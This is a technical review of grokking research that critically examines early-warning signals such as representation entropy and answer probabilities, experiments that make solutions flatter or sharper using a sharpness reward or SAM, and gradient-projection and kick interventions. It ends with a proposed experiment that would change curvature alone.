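Truong and colleagues trained one-layer transformers on 20% of the pairs for addition modulo 97. They recorded the activity just before the output layer for 512 training examples and measured how evenly it was spread over 128 directions. Their measure, an entropy, is 1 if the spread is perfectly even and 0 if all the activity lies along one direction. It fell from about 0.78 to 0.61 by the time the network generalised, which is equivalent to going from 44 equally used directions to 19.

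A rapid fall in entropy preceded generalisation in all ten runs, by 1,020 steps on average. The proposed threshold of 0.609 is less useful as a warning because it is the average entropy at the moment of generalisation. Individual runs ranged from 0.584 to 0.654, so some networks generalised before their entropy fell to the threshold. Three of five further runs also generalised before reaching it.

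Truong and colleagues also forecast when each run would generalise from its entropy, using a formula fitted to the other nine runs. This is closer to a proper test than anything reported for the commutator defect. But the headline error of about 3% is for forecasts made at the last measurement before generalisation. They measured at least every 200 steps, and runs took 14,360 steps on average, so forecasting immediate generalisation at that point would have been off by at most about 1.4%.

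The reported average advance warning is 12,370 steps, counted from the first time the forecast came within 20% of the right answer. Nobody can identify that moment during a run, because doing so requires knowing the right answer. A forecast that ignores the network can also come this close. For three of the five further runs, predicting the median of the other four would have been within 20% before training started.

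Entropy seems to contain some information about timing. It explained about half the variation in the remaining time, while weight size explained 7%. In the five further runs, the number of steps already taken would explain only about 12%. The comparison with training loss puts the loss at a disadvantage because it uses the share of training examples answered wrongly instead. That share is close to zero throughout the plateau even if the loss is still falling.

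On a task with permutations of five objects, the rule detected the fall before generalisation in only five of ten runs. Truong and colleagues attribute the misses to the detection window of 1,000 steps, which is long for networks that generalise after about 4,400. The rule also gave a false alarm in a feedforward network trained on addition modulo 41, where entropy fell to 0.15, far below the threshold, but test accuracy stayed near zero for 80,000 steps.

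Measuring how closely the representation lined up with the wave patterns that networks use to solve modular addition would have exposed that false alarm. This alignment grew gradually in the transformers but hardly at all in the feedforward network. Howe needed a second signal for the same reason. However, measuring alignment works only if the experimenter already knows what the general rule looks like.

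Truong and colleagues also tried to stop the entropy from falling by blending a tenth of another example's representation into each example's own. Generalisation occurred about 5,000 steps later on average (p = 0.044). Blending also corrupts the information that reaches the output layer, though, and this could have caused the delay instead.

#### Answer probabilities

Only Wang and colleagues report a false-alarm rate for a fixed rule on held-out runs. Every two steps, they record the probabilities that a transformer assigns to the right answers for 100 training examples, and summarise them with 19 percentiles. They then fit a simple linear model to how these percentiles change over each window of 500 steps. The linear model fits well while training moves smoothly, but its error rises when the network reorganises. The alarm goes off if the error exceeds ten times the run's baseline in two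 consecutive windows.

Five of the 17 held-out runs generalised within the limit of 6,000 steps. These are the results for three versions of the rule:

| Alarm rule | Generalising runs caught | False alarms | Median lead (steps) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 5 times baseline once | 5 of 5 | 11 of 12 | 1,774 |
| Above 10 times baseline in two windows | 4 of 5 | 6 of 12 | 1,068 |
| Above 20 times baseline once | 2 of 5 | 3 of 12 | Not given |

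With the middle rule, which Wang and colleagues had chosen in advance, four of ten alarms were correct. The chance that a run would generalise was therefore 40% after an alarm, only 11 percentage points above the 29% for all runs. Random alarms in half of all runs would catch at least four of the five runs that generalised about 19% of the time. The lead time is also uncertain, with a 95% interval from 142 to 2,426 steps. The same rule produced no alarms on another set of seeds.

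The underlying score seems to separate generalising from non-generalising runs better than the rule does. In the held-out set, a randomly chosen generalising run scores higher than a randomly chosen non-generalising run about 93% of the time. A better threshold might therefore exist, but it would need testing on new runs. The error tends to peak about 1,000 steps after generalisation, so any early warning must come from the start of its rise.

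Wang and colleagues compared their error signal with the overall size of the weights, which takes almost no computation. Weight size was better at showing which runs would generalise, but the error was better at showing when. In a set of 22 runs, weight size ranked generalising runs above the others 98% of the time. The highest error in each run did so only 41% of the time, worse than guessing, because networks without weight decay had the largest errors. When both signals had thresholds meant to allow false alarms in half of the runs, the error flagged 75% of the generalising runs, with a median lead of about 270 steps, and weight size flagged none.

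Weight size may have done so well only because it reveals the weight-decay setting. That setting differed between runs, and every network of the standard size with a weight decay of 1 generalised within the limit. "Non-generalising" also means only that a run had not generalised by step 6,000, and without weight decay some of these networks take more than 500,000 steps to generalise. A harder test would use runs that differ only in their random seed, like the five feedforward networks of Manir and Rupa, one of which had not generalised by the end of training. Picking out that network early would require information that the settings don't provide.

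## Making solutions flatter or sharper on purpose

Timing alone can't show whether flatness helps a network generalise, so experimenters have also changed flatness on purpose. Han and colleagues made networks sharper and concluded that generalisation requires flatness, while Harwani made them flatter with sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) and concluded that flatness does not drive generalisation.

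Both claims could be right. Flatness is sufficient for generalisation if every flat network generalises, and necessary if every network that generalises is flat. Even if it is neither, flatness could still make networks generalise sooner.

### Rewarding sharpness

Han and colleagues subtracted a reward from the training loss:

cross-entropy − λ · R, where R = ‖W‖² · (1 − ‖p‖²) · ‖φ‖²

Here W is the last layer's weight matrix, p the list of class probabilities the network outputs, φ the features the last layer receives, and λ the strength of the reward. R is an upper bound on relative flatness that takes much less computation than relative flatness itself, and high values mean a sharp solution. The experiments covered two image classifiers trained from scratch and two small language models fine-tuned on SST-5, a set of film-review sentences graded on a five-point scale.

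| Task and model | Accuracy without reward | Accuracy with reward | Even guessing | Share of above-chance accuracy kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet | 78% | 60% | 10% | 74% |
| ImageNet-100, vision transformer | 43% | 38% | 1% | 88% |
| SST-5, TinyBERT | 44% | 38% | 20% | 75% |
| SST-5, DistilGPT2 | 45% | 37% | 20% | 68% |

A network that classifies 60% of new CIFAR-10 images correctly has generalised, though less well than it could, whereas the memorising networks in a grokking experiment often score close to chance on new data. The table is therefore evidence that the reward lowers accuracy, but not that sharp networks can't generalise.

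Han and colleagues then removed the reward halfway through training. On CIFAR-10, accuracy climbed back to 78% and R fell from 2,210 to 1.9. But at the same time they raised the learning rate from 0.01 to 0.1, began lowering it on a schedule, added weight decay, and stopped normalising the features. They made similar changes in the other tasks. Any of these changes could have contributed to the recovery. A run that made the same changes but kept the reward would have shown how much they contributed.

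The reward brought R close to its maximum possible value. While the reward was active, the features had length 1 and the norm of W could not exceed 50. With ten classes, 1 − ‖p‖² is at most 0.9, when all classes have equal probability. R therefore can't exceed 50² × 0.9 = 2,250, and the reported value of 2,210 is 98% of that. On ImageNet-100 the norm of W was capped at 150, so the maximum was 22,275, and the reported value is 22,213.

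So the "sharp" networks had last-layer weights at the cap and were almost as unsure as possible about their own training examples, even though they still ranked the right answer first nearly every time. The CIFAR-10 figure corresponds to a probability of about 22% for the right answer, if the other nine classes share the rest equally. (The reward uses softened probabilities. If the reported figure does too, the unsoftened probability is about 42%.)

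The reward was also far stronger than the training loss it opposed. Going from even guessing to certainty lowers the cross-entropy on CIFAR-10 by ln 10, or 2.3, but gives up as much as 0.01 × 2,250 = 22.5 in reward. Han and colleagues discuss this conflict and tried other settings, each with one seed:

| λ | Cap on ‖W‖ | Largest possible reward | Validation accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | 0 | 78% |
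| 0.001 | 50 | 2.25 | Slightly below 78% |
| 0.01 | 20 | 3.6 | About 75% |
| 0.01 | 50 | 22.5 | About 60% |
| 0.01 | 100 | 90 | About 50% |

Accuracy falls steadily as the reward grows. The run with λ = 0.001 is the most informative, because its accuracy hardly fell even though its relative flatness stayed high, which indicates a sharp minimum. Han and colleagues comment that a moderate reward can lead to a sharp minimum without much loss of performance. This result is hard to reconcile with the claim that flatness is necessary.

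Their only evidence from real grokking is the coincidence in time on modular arithmetic, seen in curves averaged over three seeds. They did not apply the sharpness reward to that task.

### An independent repeat

*When a Flatness Proxy Is Not a Function* (Opazo, 2026) repeated the CIFAR-10 experiment with five pairs of runs. Rewarded networks were on average 10.6 percentage points less accurate than their controls, with a range from 7.0 to 16.6, so the loss of accuracy is a real effect. The networks recovered after the reward was removed and the optimiser settings were changed.

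The grokking-like delay was less reliable. Opazo counted a delay only if a network memorised its training data and scored at least ten points below its control on the test set. Of the five runs, three memorised but scored too close to their controls, and two scored far enough below their controls but had not memorised. With Han and colleagues' released code, one of three seeds met both conditions. The result on modular addition was inconclusive. No rewarded run generalised the required 3,000 steps later than its control, but three had still not generalised when training stopped at step 100,000.

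Opazo also objects that R can change when the network's predictions don't. The last layer has one row of weights for each class. Adding the same numbers to every row shifts all the output scores by the same amount, which leaves the probabilities unchanged. Suppose there are two classes and one feature, with weights 1 and −1. Adding 3 to both gives 4 and 2. This raises ‖W‖² from 2 to 20 and makes R ten times larger, although the probabilities and the exact relative flatness stay the same.

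This affects training as well as measurement. Opazo took 45 trained networks, made a copy of each with the same outputs but an R 100 times larger, and trained both versions for one step with the reward. The two versions then made different predictions in all 45 pairs. The increase in R was deliberately extreme, whereas in five ordinary CIFAR-10 networks the shared part of the rows raised R by only 10 to 12% at first, and weight decay gradually removed it. But the reward makes the shared part grow, and without a cap it grew uncontrollably within four epochs in all five runs. An experiment with this reward therefore changes a quantity that depends partly on how the network stores its function.

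### Seeking flat regions with SAM

SAM tries to lower the highest loss within a distance ρ of the current weights. One step works like this:

1. Compute the gradient g at the current weights w.
2. Move a distance ρ uphill, to w + ρ · g/‖g‖.
3. Compute the gradient there.
4. Go back to w and update the weights with the second gradient.

Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) favours flat minima because the highest loss within a distance ρ of a minimum grows with the curvature there. SAM estimates this highest loss by moving the weights uphill by ρ. The estimate assumes that the loss is nearly linear over that distance, which becomes less accurate as ρ grows. Each training step needs two gradients instead of one, so it takes roughly twice the computation.

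Harwani trained one- and two-layer transformers on addition modulo 97 and 113, using 30% of the pairs, full-batch gradients and five seeds per setting. The SAM runs covered nine values of ρ from 0.01 to 1.25. A run counted as generalising if it passed 99% accuracy on both training and held-out pairs. None of the 20 runs with neither SAM nor weight decay generalised, nor did any of the 180 with SAM alone. Of the 200 runs with weight decay, most of which also used SAM, 198 generalised.

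The figures are for addition modulo 97, with ρ = 0.5 wherever SAM was used. "Relative flatness" is the upper bound R that Han and colleagues used. The accuracies and curvatures are averages at the end of training.

| Layers | Training | Runs that generalised | Held-out accuracy | Largest eigenvalue | Relative flatness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Neither | 0 of 5 | 26% | 0.0017 | 27 |
| 1 | SAM | 0 of 5 | 31% | 0.0003 | 2.3 |
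| 1 | Weight decay | 5 of 5 | 99.9% | 0.16 | 15 |
| 1 | Both | 5 of 5 | 100% | 1.1 | 759 |
| 2 | Neither | 0 of 5 | 35% | 4.1 | 1,669 |
| 2 | SAM | 0 of 5 | 30% | 0.001 | 0.9 |
| 2 | Weight decay | 4 of 5 | 82% | 23,300 | 3.8 million |
| 2 | Both | 5 of 5 | 100% | 5.3 | 2,192 |

The huge sharpness values for two-layer networks with weight decay alone probably come from instability late in training. In the matching runs modulo 113, all five networks passed 99% accuracy, but their average at the end was only 88%, so some had lost accuracy by then. The huge values also dominate any average over all the weight-decay runs. The contrast in the one-layer networks is smaller but more trustworthy.

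Many of the memorising networks still got about 30% of the held-out pairs right, compared with 1% for guessing. A network that had memorised its training pairs and treated a + b and b + a alike would be expected to get this score if the split counted the two orders as separate pairs, though the paper describes the pairs as unordered. In one setting with SAM alone, the five runs averaged 44% with a standard deviation of 18 points, so at least one must have got more than half right. SAM alone raised average accuracy by five to nine points in three of the four combinations of depth and modulus, and lowered it by four points in the other.

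### Whether flatness is enough

Networks trained with SAM alone were the flattest by both measures in the table, but they kept memorising. This is strong evidence that a low value of either measure doesn't guarantee generalisation. Han and colleagues never claimed that it did, since their theory also requires representative features.

High confidence could also explain the SAM networks' low curvature values, so it is less clear that these networks were flat in any deeper sense. Harwani does not report the networks' training loss or confidence. A fairer comparison would scale each network's output scores to the same average confidence before measuring its curvature.

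Theory supports the same conclusion without relying on confidence. Wen, Li and Ma (2023), in *Sharpness Minimization Algorithms Do Not Only Minimize Sharpness To Achieve Better Generalization*, studied networks with one hidden layer, trained with squared error. Each input is a list of d numbers, each 1 or −1, and the correct output is the product of the first two. They measured sharpness by the Hessian trace and compared all solutions that fit the training data perfectly.

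The result depends on small details of the network. If the hidden units have no bias (a constant added to each unit's input), all the flattest solutions generalise, given enough examples. With biases, some of the flattest solutions memorise each example in a separate unit and fail on every new input, while others generalise perfectly. In experiments, SAM did not find the ones that generalise. With a simplified form of layer normalisation, the flattest solutions again include both kinds, but SAM found the ones that generalise. Wen and colleagues conclude that SAM must sometimes help for reasons other than flatness.

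The number of input dimensions may matter too. In *Stable Minima of ReLU Neural Networks Suffer from the Curse of Dimensionality*, Liang et al. (2025) give a theoretical explanation of why flat minima can generalise badly when this number is high.

### Sharp networks that generalise

A single sharp network that generalises is enough to refute the strict claim that flatness is necessary, and Harwani's results contain many. In the table above, one-layer networks trained with both SAM and weight decay got every held-out pair right with a relative flatness of 759, compared with 27 for the networks that memorised. Modulo 113, with ρ = 1, the values were 2,072 and 48. Han and colleagues based their claim on this same measure.

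A narrower version of the claim could still be true. Han and colleagues observed relative flatness falling within a run, while Harwani's values come only from the end of training. A network could in principle become flatter as it generalises and still finish sharper than a very confident network that memorised.

In *A Function-Centric Perspective on Flat and Sharp Minima*, Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Yannakoudakis (2025) trained ResNet-18 image classifiers on CIFAR-10 with ten seeds, using the same initial weights and data order for every method.

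| Training | Test accuracy | Relative flatness |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 72.0% | 35 |
| Weight decay | 72.1% | 60 |
| SAM | 79.4% | 75 |
| Augmentation (random rotations and crops) | 88.6% | 2,903 |
| Augmentation and SAM | 90.8% | 4,971 |

The most accurate networks were over 140 times sharper than the least accurate ones. SAM also doubled relative flatness (lower values mean flatter), so one can't assume that networks trained with SAM are flatter. Confidence again explains part of the difference. The plain networks got all their training images right and were badly overconfident on new ones, whereas those trained with augmentation and SAM got about 98% of the training images right and were well calibrated.

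Mason-Williams and colleagues also trained small networks to separate points on an inner ring from points on an outer one. As the rings moved closer together, relative flatness rose, meaning the solutions became sharper. Generalisation stayed constant, with every network classifying every test point correctly. In this task, sharpness reflected how narrow the gap between the classes was.

Han and colleagues do not appear to have published a reply to Harwani or Opazo. In their paper, they already concede that encouraging flatness does little to improve generalisation, and they suggest that relative flatness may be more useful as a diagnostic than as a training target. On the evidence so far, low relative flatness is neither sufficient nor necessary for generalisation, at least across networks trained in different ways.

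### Harwani's theorem in numbers

Harwani explains the experiments with a theorem about the same product-of-two-signs task, using a network with biases. The theorem compares a memorising solution, which has one hidden unit for each of the n training examples, with a generalising solution, which has one for each pattern of the first C inputs, so many examples share a unit. Both solutions have a scale r that multiplies the weights into each hidden unit and divides the weight out of it, so changing r doesn't change the network's output.

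With d = 10, C = 2, r = 1 and n = 50, the two solutions compare as follows:

| | Memorising | Generalising |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden units | 50 | 4 |
| Hessian trace | 12 | 12 |
| Squared norm of the weights | 50 × 92 = 4,600 | 4 × 4 = 16 |
| Largest eigenvalue | 0.24 | At least 1 |

The first two parts of the theorem, equal traces and unequal norms, illustrate how weight decay could favour the general rule even when flatness, measured by the trace, is the same.

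The theorem doesn't give the largest eigenvalue of the generalising solution, but it is easy to calculate. When the network fits its data perfectly, the Hessian is the average of gᵢgᵢᵀ over the examples, where gᵢ is the gradient of the output on example i. In both solutions, every gᵢ has a squared length of 12. In the memorising solution, the gradients are perpendicular because each involves a different unit. The trace is spread evenly over 50 directions, so each has an eigenvalue of 12/50 = 0.24.

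In the generalising solution, the gradients of examples that share a unit have a common part, made up of the entries for the unit's output weight, its bias and its weights on the first two inputs. This part has a squared length of 4. The largest of the four groups contains at least a quarter of the examples, so the curvature along its common part is at least 4/4 = 1. The memorising solution's largest eigenvalue is as small as gradients of this length allow, so by this measure sharing features makes a solution sharper.

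This is a problem for the third part of the theorem, which is meant to explain why SAM speeds up generalisation. Gradient descent with learning rate η is stable at a minimum if the largest eigenvalue λ is below 2/η. For SAM, Harwani replaces λ with λ(1 + γλ), where γ is proportional to ρ, using an approximation from *A Unified Stability Analysis of SAM vs SGD* (Chang and Khanna, 2025). This makes SAM's limit stricter, so for some scales r the memorising solution is stable under gradient descent but unstable under SAM.

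That is correct, but the theorem doesn't establish whether the generalising solution is stable under the same conditions. With η = 1, the stability limit is 2. As γ increases from zero, the generalising solution becomes unstable at or before γ = 1, and the memorising solution at about γ = 31. At equal scale, SAM would drive the network out of the generalising solution first, which is the opposite of what the explanation requires.

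Weight decay could partly restore the stability argument, because it also changes the scale. If each solution shrinks to the r that minimises its norm, r falls to about 0.32 for the memorising solution and 0.76 for the generalising one. The largest eigenvalue is then 2.1 for the memorising solution and, with balanced data, about 1.4 for the generalising one, so SAM would destabilise the memorising solution first. But only the memorising solution's eigenvalue is proportional to 1/n, so the order reverses again above about 73 examples. Even with 50 examples, chance imbalances in the data could reverse it. More data therefore weakens the stability argument, although it strengthens the norm argument.

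Chang and Khanna argue that mini-batch training favours solutions that generalise. They use coherence, a measure of how much the examples share directions of curvature. A coherent solution is more stable because different mini-batches push the weights in similar directions. This can't explain Harwani's results on modular addition, which came from full-batch training and so involved no mini-batch noise.

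It would also help very little in the worked example. The mini-batch limit depends on the largest eigenvalue divided by the coherence. That ratio is 0.24 for the memorising solution and only slightly lower for the generalising one, because sharing features raises both the eigenvalue and the coherence. In a small network that Chang and Khanna trained, SAM with ρ = 0.1 roughly halved the coherence, from 134 to 66.

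### Why SAM might speed up generalisation

Whatever the explanation, SAM combined with weight decay shortened the delay. The table gives the best result for each network. Since training was full-batch, one epoch is one step. The last column divides the speed-up by two because SAM computes two gradients per step.

| Network and task | Epochs with weight decay alone | Best speed-up in epochs | ρ | Speed-up per gradient |
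|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 layer, modulo 97 | 11,169 | 4.0 | 1 | 2.0 |
| 1 layer, modulo 113 | 5,538 | 3.4 | 1 | 1.7 |
| 2 layers, modulo 113 | 11,266 | 2.0 | 0.2 | 1.0 |
| 2 layers, modulo 97 | 6,770 | 1.6 | 0.5 | 0.8 |

The two-layer networks saved no computation. The figures also somewhat overstate the benefit, because each is the best result from nine values of ρ, with only five seeds per value. Harwani also found speed-ups, measured in epochs, on images and text, but some of the thresholds for success were low. On IMDb, where the network classifies film reviews as positive or negative, the threshold was 54% accuracy, and guessing gives 50%.

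In *A Hessian View of Grokking in Mathematical Reasoning*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues reached a similar result with a different method. They trained a transformer similar to GPT-2 on arithmetic. Grokking required strong weight decay, but the training loss then oscillated heavily. Adding random noise to the weights during training, which penalises the Hessian trace, smoothed out the oscillations. Combining the noise with weight decay sped up grokking by at least 50% compared with existing methods on seven tasks. The benefit could come from flatter solutions or from steadier training.

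Flatness at the end of training doesn't explain the speed-up in Harwani's one-layer networks. Adding SAM to weight decay made the final networks sharper in 17 of 18 settings when measured by the largest eigenvalue, and in all 18 when measured by relative flatness. The networks could have been flatter during the delay before generalisation, but the study doesn't report their curvature then.

Weight size is another possible explanation. Dividing the largest eigenvalue by its norm-scaled version gives a rough estimate of the squared norm of the weights. For one-layer networks trained with weight decay alone, this was about 4,400 on the modulo-113 task and 2,200 on the modulo-97 task. Adding SAM at ρ = 1 brought it to about 1,000 on both. SAM may limit how much the weights grow during memorisation, so that weight decay has less growth to reverse. Without weight decay, networks trained with SAM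 on the modulo-113 task had a squared norm of roughly 3,500 to 5,600, similar to the 4,700 for networks trained with neither.

An experimenter could separate the two explanations by recording the weight norm throughout a run with weight decay alone, then training with SAM while rescaling the weights at each step to match the recorded norm. If the speed-up disappeared, SAM would have worked by keeping the weights small. If it remained, flatness during the delay would be a more plausible cause, and comparing the curvature of the two runs when their predictions are equally confident would test it.

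## Blocking and pushing directions of movement

Xu tested the causal claim by interfering with how the weights move, not by making solutions flatter. The learned subspace is the few directions that account for most of a run's movement. If training is stuck there, blocking movement out of the subspace should prevent generalisation, and pushing the weights out should make generalisation happen sooner.

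### Blocking the way out

In modular arithmetic, Xu trained networks normally to find 16 learned directions, then trained again and altered the gradient at every step after step 500. If g_in is the part of the gradient inside the learned subspace and g_out is the rest, the network trains on

g_in + (1 − s) · g_out

where s is the strength of the suppression. At s = 0.75, generalisation came 600 to 800 steps later than usual on all four operations. At s = 1, none of the 12 runs generalised. As a control, Xu repeated the experiment with 16 random directions. At intermediate strengths, this changed the time to generalise by less than 50 steps, but at s = 1 it also prevented generalisation.

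The paper gives two conflicting accounts of this result. The first is that grokking requires movement along the learned directions. But the formula leaves that movement at full strength and removes all other movement, so the result can only show that movement along the learned directions is not enough. The second is that the gradient outside the subspace is necessary, which fits the formula better. Xu also concludes that the growth of curvature outside the subspace is necessary. That doesn't follow, because the intervention leaves the loss landscape unchanged but removes most of the gradient, and a network that can barely move will fail to learn in any landscape.

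Full suppression may also have caused the failures by letting the embeddings and output layer shrink. The learned directions lie entirely in the attention matrices, so at s = 1 the other 159,000 or so weights receive no gradient, while weight decay presumably continues to shrink them. By the time an ordinary run generalises, they would be at 9% of their size. Training accuracy would show whether the network kept what it had memorised.

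The attention weights don't stay inside the learned subspace, because Adam divides each weight's gradient by that gradient's recent size. With two weights, a steady gradient of (3, 1) becomes a step of about (1, 1), which points in a different direction. The learned directions may also partly reflect weight decay rather than learning. *The Lifecycle of the Spectral Edge* (2026) describes the leading direction of recent updates as driven by the gradient before generalisation and by weight decay afterwards.

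### Why the random control changed so little

The random control appears to show that the learned directions are special, since suppressing the gradient outside random ones made almost no difference. Adam offers a simpler explanation. Sixteen random directions out of 290,000 hold only about √(16/290,000), or 0.7%, of the gradient's length. The control therefore multiplies nearly the whole gradient by 1 − s, and both of Adam's running averages shrink to match:

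m → (1 − s) · m and √v → (1 − s) · √v

m / √v → (1 − s) · m / ((1 − s) · √v) = m / √v

The update is the same as before, apart from the tiny constant ε, so the control had almost no effect except just after step 500, while the averages still contained older, larger gradients. At s = 0.75 and with Xu's settings, this effect lasts about 250 steps and reduces total movement by roughly the amount covered in 80 ordinary steps. Under plain gradient descent, the same control would have made every step a quarter as long.

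The argument also changes how to interpret the main experiment. Because Adam cancels any overall scaling, training on g_in + ¼ g_out is almost the same as training on 4 g_in + g_out. This leaves updates to weights outside the attention matrices unchanged, but shifts updates inside them towards the directions of the earlier run. The delay at s = 0.75 may therefore come from exaggerating those directions rather than from a lack of movement in other directions. A fair control would use 16 unrelated directions that contain as much of the gradient as the learned ones.

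### Restricting only the attention weights

Xu (2026), in *Gradient-Direction Sensitivity Reveals Linear-Centroid Coupling Hidden by Optimizer Trajectories*, later ran a cleaner experiment. Xu restricted the gradient only in the attention weights and let all other weights train normally. Each step either removed three directions from the gradient or kept only those three. The directions were the main ones in recent training or random ones redrawn at each step. These are the results for modular addition, averaged over three seeds.

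| Gradient for the attention weights | Steps to generalise |
|---|---|
| Unchanged | 3,358 |
| Three learned directions removed | 3,300 |
| Three random directions removed | 3,358 |
| Only three learned directions kept | 1,525 |
| Only three random directions kept | 1,425 |

Removing the learned directions made no difference, while blocking movement in nearly all other directions more than halved the time to generalise. Random directions worked as well as learned ones. Xu concludes that the number of directions matters but their identity doesn't, which is hard to reconcile with the earlier claim that grokking needs specific learned directions. Although the first experiment used a fixed set of 16 directions and the second a changing set of three, the contrast suggests that the 12 failures had more to do with cutting off the other weights than with confining the attention weights.

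Xu's explanation is that most attention movement is redundant. The random condition also allows a more radical explanation, in which the other weights may be able to learn addition while attention stays practically frozen, and training the attention weights may only slow them down. The part of the gradient that lies in three random directions has a cosine of only √(3/131,072), or about 0.005, with the full gradient, and Adam then scales it back up, so the attention weights receive mostly noise. When Xu instead restricted the finished AdamW update to random directions, the attention weights moved at about 0.5% of their normal speed, and the networks generalised after 1,467 steps, compared with 3,342 without the restriction.

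Comparing the two versions also shows how Adam can create an apparent effect. Removing the learned directions from the finished update made generalisation on addition 1.21 times faster. The speed-up vanished when Xu instead removed them from the gradient, before it entered Adam's running averages. Without weight decay, no network generalised within 8,000 steps, whether or not its movement was restricted, though this check used only one seed.

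### Kicks and noise

To test whether order-dependence can trigger grokking, Xu pushed the weights along commutator directions, meaning the difference between the end points of two gradient steps taken in either order. In modular addition, the kicks came every 50 steps from step 500 and were 50 to 500 times as long as a gradient step. Control runs received kicks of the same size in random directions. All 27 runs generalised at around step 3,200, no sooner than usual. (The total fits four sizes, two kinds of kick and three seeds, plus three runs without kicks, so perhaps only 12 runs received commutator kicks.)

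The kicks may have been too small. If a gradient step means the learning rate times the gradient's length, as in the formula for the defect, then with a gradient of length 0.01 the largest kick is 500 × 0.001 × 0.01 = 0.005. AdamW can move every weight by about 0.001 per step, which is a distance of 0.54 across 290,000 weights. Noisy gradients shorten real steps, perhaps to a quarter of that, but these steps are still far longer than the kick. The largest kick would match a full AdamW step only if the gradient had a length of about 1. A kick also moves the network to a point where the landscape is not necessarily more curved, and Xu reports when these networks generalised but not whether their defect rose.

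Xu retrained networks on SCAN and the bracket task from the same initial weights, with four kinds of interference. The table also includes the unperturbed runs from the paper's learning-rate sweep, which used the same learning rates.

| Condition | SCAN, steps to generalise | Bracket depth, steps to generalise |
|---|---|---|
| Unperturbed, intervention experiment | 9,500 to 17,500 | About 2,900 |
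| Unperturbed, learning-rate sweep | 6,500; 7,000; 7,200 | 2,900; 4,400; 7,500 |
| One kick along the commutator direction | Not within the limit | About 1,500 |
| Repeated noise perpendicular to the gradient | About 8,500 | About 1,700 |
| Gradient outside the subspace suppressed | About 28,500 | About 4,500 |
| Penalty on the gradient outside the subspace | Not within the limit | Delayed |

Xu reports that noise made SCAN networks generalise about 32% sooner than the fastest unperturbed seed. But the run with noise took 8,500 steps and that seed took 9,500, a saving of only about 10%. The 32% saving and the reported 2.3-fold slowdown from suppression both imply a comparison run of 12,500 steps. More seriously, the "accelerated" run was slower than all three unperturbed runs in the sweep. Unperturbed SCAN networks at this learning rate took between 6,500 and 17,500 steps, so a difference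 of 1,000 or even 4,000 steps is weak evidence of an effect.

The suppressed SCAN run took 28,500 steps, well outside that range, so the delay is probably real. The suppressed bracket run took 4,500 steps, which is between the 4,400 and 7,500 steps that two of the unperturbed seeds took.

The best evidence for acceleration is the bracket run with the kick, which generalised in about half the time of its baseline and sooner than any of the three unperturbed seeds. If each figure came from one run and neither the kick nor the noise had any effect, the kicked run would still beat all three seeds a quarter of the time, and the kicked and noisy runs would both beat them a tenth of the time. Starting from the same weights makes a coincidence somewhat less likely than these probabilities.

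Even so, it is unclear what the kick accelerated. In the unperturbed bracket runs, most of the wait came after accuracy first reached 95%, and a kick could shorten that part without helping the network escape anything. Noise worked nearly as well as the kick, which suggests the commutator direction isn't essential.

Xu interprets the three tasks as a spectrum, with arithmetic insensitive to curvature, the bracket task responsive and SCAN in between. However, the interventions differed, as arithmetic networks received repeated kicks and the others received only one. The comparison also lists a penalty that prevented generalisation in arithmetic, although the arithmetic paper describes only projections and kicks.

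The choice of baseline is a wider problem in research on speeding up grokking. A LessWrong post, *a simple method for accelerating grokking*, points out that the 50-fold speed-up reported for a method called Grokfast is relative to training without weight decay, which took about 40,000 steps. The post's own baseline, with weight decay, took about 2,000. A 50-fold speed-up from 40,000 steps gives 800 steps, which is only 2.5 times faster than the post's baseline.

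### When removing more did less harm

In the multi-task study, Xu used the same formula to remove different shares of the gradient outside the learned subspace. The networks learned either addition and multiplication, or addition, multiplication and a sum of squares. Xu tested each share in a single run, using the same seed throughout. The two-task column gives the time to learn addition, and the three-task column gives an average over the tasks.

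| Share removed | Two tasks (limit 50,000 steps) | Three tasks (limit 60,000 steps) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 14,100 | 22,400 |
| 1% | 18,100 | 28,400 |
| 2% | 21,200 | 36,200 |
| 3% | 23,500 | 32,500 |
| 5% | 37,000 | 32,000 |
| 7% | 42,600 | 50,100 |
| 10%, 15% or 25% | Not within the limit | Not within the limit |
| 50% | 36,900 | – |

With two tasks, removing 50% of the outside gradient did less harm than removing 10%, and with three tasks, removing 5% did less harm than removing 2%. Xu suggests that the two-task network has spare capacity, so a large enough disturbance forces it to reach the general rule by another route.

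The apparent cliff at 10% may only reflect the step limit. Between 5% and 7%, each extra percentage point delayed generalisation in the two-task network by about 2,800 steps. On that trend, the 10% run would have generalised at around step 51,000, just after training stopped. The step limit doesn't explain the recovery at 50%, which may well be due to chance. Elsewhere in the paper, Xu reports that removing 25% in the two-task network with the same seed delayed generalisation only to step 23,700, but in the table, removing 25% prevented it for 50,000 steps.

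Training time also varies a lot between unperturbed runs. Three-task networks with different seeds learned addition after 13,900, 19,000 and 30,500 steps. The seed that took 30,500 steps took 25,600 in the deletion experiment's run with nothing removed, so even nominally identical runs can differ by thousands of steps.

The results at the smallest doses are the most puzzling. Under Adam, removing 1% of the outside gradient is almost the same as enlarging the inside part by 1%. It is hard to see why such a small change would delay generalisation by 29%, unless these runs are extremely sensitive to any disturbance. However, the first six two-task times rise with each increase in dose, which has a 1 in 720 probability of happening by chance. Suppression therefore probably has some effect, but measuring it would require several seeds per dose and a much higher step limit.

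### Changing curvature and little else

None of these interventions changes only curvature. SAM doesn't either, as it may also limit the growth of the weights. A cleaner experiment would push the weights towards flatter or sharper regions without changing the training loss, the gradient norm or the norm of any layer's weights.

A small change δ to the weights can alter the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian H while leaving the loss, the length of its gradient g and the norm of each layer nearly fixed. The loss changes by about gᵀδ, the squared length of the gradient by about 2(Hg)ᵀδ, and the squared norm of a layer with weights w by about 2wᵀδ. If δ is perpendicular to g, to Hg and to each layer's weights, all of these quantities stay the same to first order. The largest eigenvalue can still change, because its first-order change depends on third derivatives of the loss. If v is the sharpest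 direction, a small step along the gradient of vᵀHv, computed with v held fixed, raises that eigenvalue, and a small step the opposite way lowers it.

The experiment could run as follows:

1. Train a reference network and record the norm of each layer and the length of the gradient throughout.
2. Train copies from the same initial weights, with the same batches and learning rate, until they have memorised the training data.
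3. Every ten steps, find the direction that lowers the largest eigenvalue fastest, and subtract its components along g, Hg and each layer's weights.
4. Add a small push in the remaining direction straight to the weights, so that Adam cannot rescale it.
5. Rescale each layer to its recorded norm, and shorten the pushes if the gradient's length drifts away from the reference.

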